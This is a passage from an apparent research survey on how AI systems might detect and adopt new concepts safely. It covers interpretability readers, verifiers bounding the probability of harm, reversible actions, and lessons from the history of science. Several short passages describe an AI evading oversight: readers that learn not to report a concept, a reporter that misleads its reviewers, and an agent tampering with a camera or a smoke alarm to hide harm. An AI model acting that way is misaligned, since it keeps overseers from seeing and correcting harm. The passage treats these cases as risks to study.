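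In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions in ordinary English about another model's internal activity. The trained models found a hidden word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used internal activity. For a hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%.

Such a reader is a trained model, so its answers may not come from the activity it is reading. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They gave one reader the activity of a Llama 3 model and asked it factual questions. It got 64% right, and so did an ordinary Llama 3 model that was given only the original text. When the reader and the model it was reading had learned different facts, the reader often answered with the facts it had learned itself.

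Training a reader on the system it will inspect can make the reader less reliable. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) studied models that hid a secret word. In the setting with the clearest effect, readers trained on the original model found the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for readers trained on models with a different secret and 35% for readers trained on models with the same secret. The word was still detectable inside the readers in this last group, but they had learned not to report it. A reader retrained after every ontology extension might therefore learn not to report the concept it was meant to check.

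A newer method needs no labelled answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to describe a model's activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activity. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

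The descriptions often include false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading them for recurring themes and checking those themes in other ways. A concept with no name might also be part of the 20–40% that the descriptions miss.

Another possibility is to train a model to report for a better judge than people can provide. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check users' sums, with a reward that often favoured agreeing with a wrong answer. Each training prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. The test prompt described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, which the model had never seen in training. The model agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training, though the method failed in three of nine runs. In the vault, this would mean asking the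 reporter to simulate a person who can't be fooled.

As in the experiments with planetary orbits, the researchers already knew the answers they were looking for. People would have no known answer to check against if an AI had invented the concept itself.

### Designs with a separate world model

Developers could build the world model as a separate part that people can inspect, instead of searching a finished network for its concepts. In the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal (Dalrymple et al., 2024), a world model predicts the effects of actions, a specification defines which states are unacceptable, and a verifier checks whether an action or policy would violate the specification.

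Any guarantee is relative to the world model. A proof that the robot won't start a fire doesn't rule out a fire from a spoon sparking in the microwave if the model can't represent that event. When the model gains a concept of metal, someone has to decide which of the new states are unacceptable, and the verifier has to repeat its checks. A translation map could provide a first draft of the new specification, but it could merge states that differ only in ways people care about.

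In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another answers questions by weighing those theories. The answers can be trusted only if the part that generates theories can produce one close enough to the truth. Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail that blocks another system's dangerous actions. A new concept would arrive as part of a new theory, and Scientist AI would then need to work out what counts as harm under that theory.

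In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) treat harm as a yes-or-no variable whose probability depends on the theory, so uncertainty about what the specification means becomes part of the uncertainty about theories. They also point out that an agent might tamper with whatever records harm. A robot that disables a smoke alarm before starting a fire is one example, and one that tampers with the vault's camera would be another.

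*Research Agenda*, a 2025 plan for standalone world models, aims for a model that people could read like a large computer program, with no agent attached. The method would compress a huge and varied dataset into the shortest possible description in a language people understand, such as Python. If the best description required new concepts, the shortest way to define them should be a chain of simple steps from familiar ones. Using an opaque neural network instead would make the description longer, because it would have to include every parameter.

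Python can express any computable theory, so this plan leaves out fewer possibilities than the others. But it assumes that the world can be described in simple layers and that a computer can find the description in a reasonable time. People would trace a new concept's definition back to terms they know, then decide how the specification should refer to it. The definition would show how the concept works in the model, but people would still have to find out what it corresponds to in the kitchen. The plan's author considers the theory well developed for only one of its three parts, learning high-level concepts from low-level data. Recognising the same concept in different data is not yet formalised, and work on dividing the data into suitable sets has barely begun.

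### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues show how a verifier could use a whole set of theories. It multiplies each theory's current probability by the probability of harm that the theory predicts. It then picks the theory with the largest product, which they call the cautious theory, and treats that theory's probability of harm as an upper limit.

Suppose the robot considers microwaving a dish with a gold rim:

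| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rim makes no difference | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| The rim may damage the oven | 8% | 30% | 0.024 |
| The rim usually starts a fire | 2% | 90% | 0.018 |

The average probability of harm is about 4%. The verifier uses 30% instead because the second theory has the largest product. Bengio and colleagues prove that if the observations are independent draws and the true theory had a positive prior, then with probability one this limit eventually becomes valid and stays valid. They don't say how long that takes. If the third theory is true, 30% is still too low.

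Ville's theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its prior. This bound applies from the start and doesn't require independent observations. Suppose the robot assumes that the true theory's prior was at least 10% and sets δ to 5%. The threshold is then 0.5%, and all three theories meet it, so the verifier uses the highest figure, 90%, and blocks the action. A smaller assumed prior lowers the threshold, so more theories pass. In a very large hypothesis space, some surviving theory may predict disaster for almost any action, which makes this rule as cautious as worst-case choice.

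Both limits fail if the truth is outside the hypothesis space. By Berk's theorem, the probability then concentrates on the closest false theories, which may be badly wrong about harm. A robot with no theory about metal might have only the first row of the table, so its limit would be 0.1%. If someone later adds the right theory, the protection begins only then. The catch-all can't provide that protection by itself because it doesn't predict any particular probability of harm.

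### Traps and actions that can be undone

A trap is an action whose bad consequences nobody can undo, so an agent can't learn to avoid it by trying it. Suppose an agent must press one of two identical-looking buttons on a machine, and one of them destroys the machine. Always pressing the left button fails if that is the bad one, and tossing a coin fails half the time. No learning rule can do better, because the agent finds out which button is bad only after pressing one. To avoid the trap, it needs evidence from safer actions or advice from someone who knows.

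An agent that suspects it is missing a concept should therefore consider whether it can undo an action. Suppose the robot has no concept of metal and wants to heat a burger on the gold-rimmed dish. According to every hypothesis it has, using the microwave is safe and worth 10 points. Moving the burger to a pan and heating it on the hob is slower and worth 9, so by these estimates the robot should choose the microwave.

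Now suppose it gives the catch-all a probability of 1%. If something is missing from its model, it guesses that there is a 20% chance of an unpleasant surprise. With the microwave, the surprise could be a fire that costs 1,000 points. On the hob, the robot can watch the pan and turn off the heat, so it would lose at most 20. The expected values are

microwave: 0.998 × 10 − 0.002 × 1,000 = 7.98

hob: 0.998 × 9 − 0.002 × 20 ≈ 8.94

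The robot should now choose the hob. The choice changes once the catch-all's probability exceeds about 0.5%. If asking the owner about the dish loses half a point and the owner will know the answer, asking scores about 9.5 points, which is better than either option.

The 20% and the 1,000 points are guesses, but preferring the hob doesn't depend on precise figures. If the robot can undo an action, it loses at most the effort of undoing it, whatever the missing concept turns out to be. It can still use what it learns.

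However, the robot has to use the concepts it already has to judge which actions it can undo. Suppose it moves the owner's hotel key card next to the magnetic knife strip, then puts it back. If its model lists only positions, the robot will conclude that it has undone the action completely, although the magnet may have erased the card. Doing nothing can also lead to harm the robot can't undo, for example when a pan is about to catch fire.

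### Adopting a concept in stages

These considerations suggest introducing a new concept in stages and keeping the old model available throughout.

The robot first proposes magnetism as a hypothesis, with a rule for how it affects objects and a list of the old predictions it changes. This can fail if no proposal contains the right concept, or if a proposal uses a familiar name for a different concept. For example, a language model might name a property "magnetic" when the code it writes depends on whether an object is shiny.

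Next, the robot tests the proposal on old data. The new model should predict the jumping spoons better and the china cups about as well as before. If every shiny object in the old data was made of steel, this test can't distinguish "magnetic" from "shiny". It can also miss rare faults. In 300 independent trials, a fault that occurs once in 100 cases has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once, but one that occurs once in 10,000 has only about a 3% chance.

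People then review the extension before the robot acts on it. They can ask for predictions about cases where the possible meanings would give different results, such as a shiny aluminium pan and a dull cast-iron one, and check them with a small magnet. They also need to decide how the goal applies to new states, such as a knife hanging from the strip. A reporter that gives the answers reviewers expect could be right on every question they can check and still mislead them about the rest. A reader of the model's internal activity provides another check, but it may miss the new concept.

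If the extension passes, the robot can use it for a limited range of actions that people believe the robot can undo. It might move spoons near the strip but not yet put anything metal in the microwave. Outside that range, the robot should act only if the old model and the new one both predict that the action is safe. This check still fails if both models lack the same concept, as with the key card.

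Limited use may also reveal little about what will happen when the robot plans more freely. A planner that compares a million plans is likely to find the ones whose value the model overestimates, even if such errors are rare in ordinary use. In the vault, this kind of search finds the plan that fools the camera. People would therefore need to repeat the checks whenever they allowed the robot to search more widely, even if its concepts had not changed.

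## What past changes in science show

People can check the household robot's idea of magnetism because they already have the concept. When scientists changed their own ontologies, there was nobody who already understood the new concepts and could check them. For each case, we can look at what showed that the old ontology was missing something, what the scientists added, which parts of the old ontology survived, and what happened to aims that people had stated in the old terms.

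### Uranus and Mercury

By the 1840s, Uranus was nearly a thirtieth of a degree from the position that Newton's theory predicted. Some astronomers wondered whether gravity followed a different law so far from the Sun. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's law and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. In September 1846 he sent the position to Johann Galle in Berlin, who found Neptune the night the letter arrived, within one degree of the predicted place.

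Mercury's orbit posed a similar problem. The point of the orbit closest to the Sun slowly moves round, mostly because other planets pull on Mercury, but Le Verrier reported in 1859 that it moves slightly faster than their pull explains. The excess is about 43 arcseconds a century, or one degree every 8,400 years. He proposed another unseen planet, or a group of small bodies, inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor then told him about seeing a dot cross the Sun that March, and in January 1860 Le Verrier announced the discovery of a planet called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades but never confirmed that it existed.

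In 1894 Asaph Hall tried adjusting a parameter, the exponent in Newton's law of gravity, to explain why Mercury's orbit rotates 43 arcseconds a century more than the law predicts. If gravity weakens with distance as 1/r^(2+δ), the closest point of an orbit advances by about πδ radians each time round. Mercury makes 415 orbits a century, so δ would have to be about 0.00000016. But the same δ would shift the Moon's orbit by about 140 arcseconds a century, and by 1903 Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled out a shift that large.

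Einstein's general relativity, in which mass curves space and time, solved the problem in 1915. It adds an advance per orbit of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit and e a measure of how elongated it is. For Mercury this is 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 43 arcseconds a century, and the formula has no number left to adjust.

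A third anomaly came from a measurement error. Uranus still seemed to stray slightly from its predicted orbit after astronomers accounted for Neptune's pull, so Percival Lowell began searching for a "Planet X". Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto in 1930, but the discovery of Pluto's moon in 1978 showed that Pluto was far too light to be responsible. In 1989 the Voyager 2 probe measured Neptune's mass as about half a percent less than astronomers had assumed, and the discrepancy disappeared when they used the new value.

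A betting test would have flagged all three errors, since each was persistent and regular. But astronomers couldn't tell from the errors alone whether they needed a new object, a new law or a better value for an old number. They found out by checking consequences elsewhere. For example, they searched the sky where Uranus's unseen neighbour was predicted to be, checked the Moon's orbit, and measured the bending of starlight near the Sun during the 1919 eclipse. A machine that proposes a new concept should therefore also propose a test that doesn't involve the anomaly that prompted the concept.

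Most of Newton's predictions remained accurate enough to use after Einstein's general relativity. The correction to the Earth's orbit is only about four arcseconds a century, and people who wanted accurate tables of the planets simply got better ones. Astronomers had also been searching for Vulcan, a planet proposed to explain Mercury's motion. The new theory explained that motion without Vulcan, so finding the planet no longer made sense as a goal, but explaining Mercury's motion still did. An agent that had stored only the instruction to find Vulcan, without the reason for it, might have kept searching.

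### Caloric

In the late eighteenth century, many scientists thought heat was a weightless fluid, called caloric, that could flow between bodies but could not be created or destroyed. This explained why a hot body and a cold one reach the same temperature when they touch. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon with a blunt drill produced heat for as long as the horses kept working, when a fluid stored in the metal should have run out. In the 1840s James Joule measured how much heat a given amount of work produces.

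In 1824, Sadi Carnot used the mistaken caloric theory of heat to prove correctly that the greatest possible efficiency of a steam engine depends only on the temperatures of its boiler and condenser. He compared the engine to a water mill, in which caloric does work by falling from the hot boiler to the cold condenser. If some engine got more work from the same fall than a reversible engine, which can also run backwards, it could drive the reversible one backwards and return all the caloric to the boiler with work to spare. That would be perpetual motion, which is impossible, so no engine can outperform a reversible one working between the same two temperatures.

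Around 1850 Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson kept this conclusion but replaced the argument for it. If heat turns into work, the better engine would let the pair of engines move heat from cold to hot with no other effect, rather than produce work from nothing. Clausius and Thomson assumed that moving heat in this way was impossible.

Carnot's concept of "caloric" combined two quantities that his successors had to separate, heat and entropy. With a boiler at 450 kelvin and a condenser at 300, an ideal engine turns 900 joules of heat into 300 joules of work. Carnot thought that all the heat reached the condenser, but only 600 joules do. The quantity that passes through unchanged is heat divided by temperature, which is 2 joules per kelvin at both ends and which Clausius later named entropy.

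When a new theory splits an old concept in two, an aim stated using the old concept can become ambiguous. Suppose a mill owner had told an engineer to waste no caloric. In terms of heat and entropy, this could mean sending no heat to the condenser, which is impossible, or producing no extra entropy, which an ideal engine achieves. The word "caloric" alone doesn't favour either reading, but the owner presumably wanted as much work as possible from each sack of coal, which favours the second.

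### Phlogiston and oxygen

Chemists before Antoine Lavoisier thought that burning substances release phlogiston into the air. They thought a candle under a jar goes out because the air can hold only so much phlogiston. The theory treated burning, rusting and breathing as the same kind of process, as modern chemistry does. But metals gain weight when they burn or rust, although the theory implied that they lose phlogiston. A few defenders suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. Lavoisier concluded that the metals take something from the air, and named it oxygen.

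Joseph Priestley collected oxygen in 1774 by heating a red compound of mercury. Because candles burned very brightly in it, he took it to be air without any phlogiston and called it "dephlogisticated air". Phlogiston does not exist, but Priestley still described correctly how to make the gas and what it was like to breathe. His mistake about phlogiston therefore did not make everything he wrote about the gas false or meaningless, and his term arguably still referred to something.

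The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed in 1978 that what Priestley's term "dephlogisticated air" referred to depended on the occasion. It referred to nothing when Priestley meant whatever remains after phlogiston has left the air, and to oxygen when he meant the gas in his flask. No single translation is right for every use, but a historian can translate each statement by asking what led Priestley to make it.

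The household robot's records may need the same treatment. If it logged "gripper slipped" whenever an object moved unexpectedly, some entries came from real slips and others from magnets. The robot can sort them after learning about magnetism only if it kept the camera images and positions behind each entry. Critics of Kitcher object that sorting Priestley's statements this way relies on hindsight, since only someone who already believes in oxygen can tell which statements were about it. That limits what Kitcher's account can prove about science, but a robot that has adopted a new concept can use hindsight to sort its own records.

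Priestley also had the practical aim of measuring how good air was for breathing. He mixed a sample with another gas and recorded how much the volume shrank. Others hoped to use such tests to find healthy places to live, but in 1783 Henry Cavendish reported that outdoor air gave practically the same result on about 60 days. The test measured oxygen well, but the healthiness of a place depended mostly on other things, such as smoke and disease, so the single aim of finding "good air" became several aims when restated in the new terms.

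### Death

Until the middle of the twentieth century, breathing, heartbeat and brain function stopped within minutes of each other, so doctors rarely had to ask which one determined death. With mechanical ventilators, a patient's brain could stop working permanently while the heart kept beating for days or longer.

In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, led by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, proposed treating permanently unconscious patients as dead if they showed no response, movement, unaided breathing or reflexes on two examinations at least 24 hours apart. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity served as confirmation. Doctors first had to rule out low body temperature and sedative drugs, which can produce the same signs. The committee argued that these patients were a burden on families and hospitals, and that the old criterion caused controversy over obtaining organs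 for transplantation. Surgeons had performed the first human heart transplant months earlier.

It was no longer clear whether some patients on ventilators were "dead", and murder, inheritance and a doctor's duty to continue treatment all depended on the answer. Doctors could still predict accurately what would happen to the heart with the ventilator on or off, so a system that monitored only its log loss would not have detected the problem.

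Defenders of the new criterion say it is a better test for what people had always meant by death. Critics reply that the body of a patient who meets it can still heal wounds and even carry a pregnancy, and that the committee changed the meaning of death for practical reasons. American law mostly accepts either criterion, but New Jersey exempts people with religious objections to the new one. In 2014, after California had declared a girl dead, her family moved her to New Jersey, where she remained on a ventilator for more than four years.

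An agent could watch for this kind of gap by listing the features that normally occur together when a term in its goal applies, and alerting people when some occur without the others. For example, a knife on a magnetic strip is out of a child's reach but in plain sight. The agent can detect the mismatch, but the Harvard case suggests that people may still disagree decades later about what should follow from it.

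### Comparing theories across a revolution

Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that rival theories can be incommensurable, meaning that scientists have no neutral language or agreed standards for comparing them point by point. Ptolemy's followers classed the Sun and the Moon as planets but not the Earth, and Copernicus did the reverse. A Copernican can list Ptolemy's planets, but Copernican laws don't use that grouping. Standards for what a theory should explain also changed. Phlogiston chemists explained why metals resemble each other by saying that they all contain phlogiston, and Lavoisier's chemistry dropped the question.

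One reply is that historians explain old theories to modern readers, so the barrier can't be absolute. Kuhn answered that learning a second language is different from being able to translate it into the first. Another reply is that followers of Ptolemy and Copernicus could still compare their predictions of where a light would appear in the sky. This seems right, though it doesn't help with questions that only one side considered important.

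If Kuhn is right, a machine should keep its old model for a while after it has a dictionary for the new one. It could compare the two on sensor records and list the questions that only the old model could answer. Kuhn's revolutions begin with a crisis in a theory, but *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a predictor has no explicit structure, people cannot identify which assumption failed and can only train it again.

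### Successful theories that were false

Many philosophers argue that a theory's success would be a miracle unless the theory were at least roughly true. Larry Laudan replied in 1981 with a list of successful theories whose central terms referred to nothing. The list included the theories of caloric, phlogiston and the ether, a medium supposed to carry light. If these theories could succeed, the success of present theories doesn't show that their terms refer to anything.

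Some defenders dispute the list because they think only surprising new predictions should count as success. Kitcher and Stathis Psillos defend a narrower claim, that the parts of a theory responsible for its success tend to survive. Carnot's conclusion, for example, needed the two temperatures and some principle ruling out perpetual motion, but not a fluid. But Carnot did use the fluid in his proof, and it took 25 years for anyone to show that he could have done without it.

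A machine whose model consists of explicit parts can do this more easily, because it can delete an assumption, rerun the model and see which previously successful predictions now fail. If none do, the model's success is no reason to trust that assumption. Until someone has made this check, Laudan's list is a reason not to treat an accurate model as proof that each of its concepts refers to something, especially when a goal depends on one of them.

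John Worrall proposed a compromise in 1989, known as structural realism. Augustin Fresnel had worked out in the 1820s how much light a surface reflects. For one direction of polarisation, the ratio of the reflected wave's amplitude to the incoming wave's is

sin(t − i) / sin(t + i)

where i is the angle at which light arrives and t the angle at which it continues into the glass, both measured from the perpendicular. For light that arrives almost head-on at ordinary glass, the ratio is about −0.2, so 4% of the energy is reflected. Fresnel thought that the amplitude described vibrations of the ether. In James Clerk Maxwell's later theory it describes an electric field, but the equation is the same. Worrall concluded that science tends to get the structure of the world right, even when it is wrong about what has that structure. Maxwell's own work had a similar history. He first used a mechanical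 model of tiny vortices, and as Shalyt and colleagues point out, physicists later discarded the vortices and kept the equations.

Critics reply that Fresnel's case is unusual because his equations survived intact, while old equations more often survive only as approximations, as Newton's did. Max Newman made an older objection against Bertrand Russell in 1928. He argued that we learn almost nothing from knowing structure alone, because any collection with enough members can be arranged to have a given structure. The claim therefore has content only if we say which relations we mean.

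Worrall's view suggests that when a machine's ontology changes, it should carry over its equations and their links to measurements, then check where the equations still hold. Natural latents give a condition under which a variable must also carry over. Neither idea would settle what to do about goals.

Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out every alternative they can think of. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford argues that they have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence supported just as well and that later scientists accepted. Charles Darwin, for example, supposed that every part of a parent's body sends particles to the reproductive cells. He never seriously considered that parent and child might be alike because both had developed from the same inherited material. Scientists today are probably missing alternatives in the same way.

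One reply to Stanford's argument about unconceived alternatives is that science now has far more people looking for them. Stanford doubts that this helps if funding and peer review favour safe ideas. His argument is also weaker when the evidence for something is more direct than the elimination of rivals. Galle saw Neptune through a telescope, whereas the case for Vulcan rested largely on the lack of a better explanation for Mercury's orbit. A machine should therefore give more weight to the catch-all hypothesis, that the right explanation is not on its list, when a concept's main support is that nothing else on the list fits. The machine can easily generate thousands of alternatives, but if they all come from a language model trained on one scientific literature, they may omit the same possibilities that the literature does.

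### The trouble with hindsight

We view these cases in hindsight, and they are famous because they led to discoveries. Other surprising results come from faulty equipment. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The main cause was a badly connected cable, a fault comparable to a robot's loose gripper.

Suppose two of every 100 lasting anomalies require a new concept, and historians of science record both but only a tenth of the others. About 17% of the recorded anomalies would then require a new concept, and a machine that took its prior from these histories would invent concepts far too readily.

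People looking back at past discoveries also overlook the proposals that failed. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) prove that if each candidate just beyond a model's data has a probability between α and β of being true, the ratio of expected discoveries to expected falsehoods among its proposals lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). With probabilities from 20% to 50%, the model will produce on average between one and four falsehoods for each discovery. On this account, the method Le Verrier used to find Neptune could also be expected to produce some false proposals, such as his planet Vulcan.

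Even the list of what survived past changes in theory is provisional, because we draw it up using today's theories. Cases that are still open avoid this problem. For example, galaxies rotate faster than the gravity of their visible matter allows. Most physicists explain this by unseen matter, much as astronomers explained oddities in Uranus's orbit by a then-unseen planet, Neptune. A minority would change the law of gravity, as general relativity did in explaining Mercury's orbit. Anyone who derives a rule from past cases for choosing between these two kinds of repair could apply it to galaxies before the answer is known.

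### Training a model on the past

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested a more direct test, which is to train a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Chinese newspaper article *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthroughs?", Zhang (张), 2026) describes a similar test by the independent researcher Michael Hla, who trained a model on text from before 1900 and prompted it with observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of a light quantum. It mostly failed, producing plausible phrases from old physics without connecting them.

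Such a lucky answer is hard to interpret. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which nobody in 1900 knew was important. The training text may contain later knowledge too. Hla's model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* notes that the standard version of a related model was trained on some data from after 1900, and describes a stricter version without it.

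It is hard to keep modern information out of a model trained on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931. They filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, but the model still contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Old books can have modern introductions, and software that transcribes scanned pages can insert modern facts. Levine and colleagues also used current Claude models to train talkie to hold conversations, which is another modern influence.

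Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took stricter precautions with their own model, TypewriterLM, in *A Language Model from 1913*. The answers in its conversational training could use only words from the historical source passage, apart from a few function words. The researchers then asked several models about 1,744 historical events. A strict score required the right year and correct details, while a lenient one required only some correct information that wasn't in the question.

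| Model | Text ends | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, lenient | Later events, strict | Later events, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, conversational version | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger instruction set | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The low scores for later events are only limited evidence that few of those events leaked into the training text, because the models also recall few of the earlier events. If TypewriterLM recalled leaked events as often as earlier ones, a lenient score of 0.6% would mean that about 3% of the later events were in its training text. Some of the 0.6% may be good guesses, but Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that the library had dated by their first issue.

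The models are also weak. On harder school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 27.9%, little better than guessing among four answers. A model this weak would probably fail to derive general relativity even if the method could succeed with a stronger one. Levine and colleagues control for weakness by training a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design, on web text. Talkie does worse than its twin on general tests, but removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halves the gap. The researchers also showed talkie a few computer programs, which no text from 1930 describes. It managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples, such as swapping a plus for a minus to turn an encoder into a decoder.

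A small model may not have an old theory to replace. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) tested a model with 110 million parameters and found that 3.3% of its outputs put the Earth at the centre of the universe. After further training on geocentric astronomy texts, the figure fell to 1.9%. The model had mostly learned to hedge in the style of medieval scholars.

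### Removing knowledge from a modern model

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) points out that retraining on old text avoids leaks by design but can't be used to evaluate an existing frontier model. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes removing a result from a trained model, along with anything that would reveal it, and testing whether the model can derive it again.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tried something similar with 20 famous algorithms and three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. They trained each model not to reveal an algorithm, then gave it a programming problem that required an equally fast algorithm. Each model made 128 attempts per algorithm. Without hints, the three models together reinvented only 11 of the 20. Two of them reinvented Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm in 55% and 88% of attempts,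 but none found Strassen's fast matrix multiplication algorithm. When given a step-by-step explanation of Strassen's algorithm, one model succeeded 88% of the time, so it could still write the program.

Zhao and colleagues treat these rates as rough upper limits, since the models probably retained some knowledge of the algorithms. The prompts also revealed that a faster method existed, which the original inventors had to find out. On the other hand, the models were small by current standards. Even a reinvented algorithm would be only a definitional extension.

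*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) implements several kinds of change that recur in the history of science as programs, rather than asking a language model to repeat a discovery. One program infers a missing quantity when a conserved total doesn't balance, and it recovered a hidden charge of 1.200 as 1.192. Another simplifies the description of a system and accepts the result if the new variables' future values can be predicted from their current ones. A useless description that gave every state the value zero passed this test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. It failed on all of them once the program also had to preserve measurements chosen in advance. A machine that revises its concepts needs the same safeguard, because it can make prediction easier by discarding information people wanted.

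### Could a language model make the leap?

Zahavy argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that no amount of scaling would let a language model pass Hassabis's test. Einstein had too little data to generalise from, and he couldn't deduce his starting principles because they were premises. He had to guess at an explanation for what he knew, which philosophers call abduction. Zahavy thinks language models have no mechanism for this. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) also discusses whether some discoveries require a change in the space of possible explanations.

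The failures of small historical models don't establish this, since those models also fail at school science. Strong models have produced new ideas in mathematics. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the equations of fluid flow that breaks down in finite time. Zhang quotes the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who calls the refutation of Erdős's conjecture a real conceptual advance that introduced small new abstractions, although it combined ideas already in the literature. Whether a model can also replace the basic terms of a physical theory remains open. The famous cases are hard to use as tests, because the models most likely to succeed were trained on text that describes how those cases ended.

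Tests on new discoveries avoid that problem. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA, and counted how often they reproduced results published after the models' training data ended. The models reproduced some of these results, but the vocabulary of elements and DNA letters was fixed in advance. *EurekaBench* (2026) tests whether agents can find the mechanisms behind data in 26 tasks from fields such as neuroscience and astrophysics. The agents predicted the data better than human scientists but fell well short in drawing scientific insights from the mechanisms. Similarly, a table of Mercury's positions could be accurate without mentioning curved space.

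Another option is to test models in worlds with different physics, as *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) does. A model can't have read about a law that someone has just invented. But people have to invent these laws, so such a test can't easily include a concept that no one has thought of yet.
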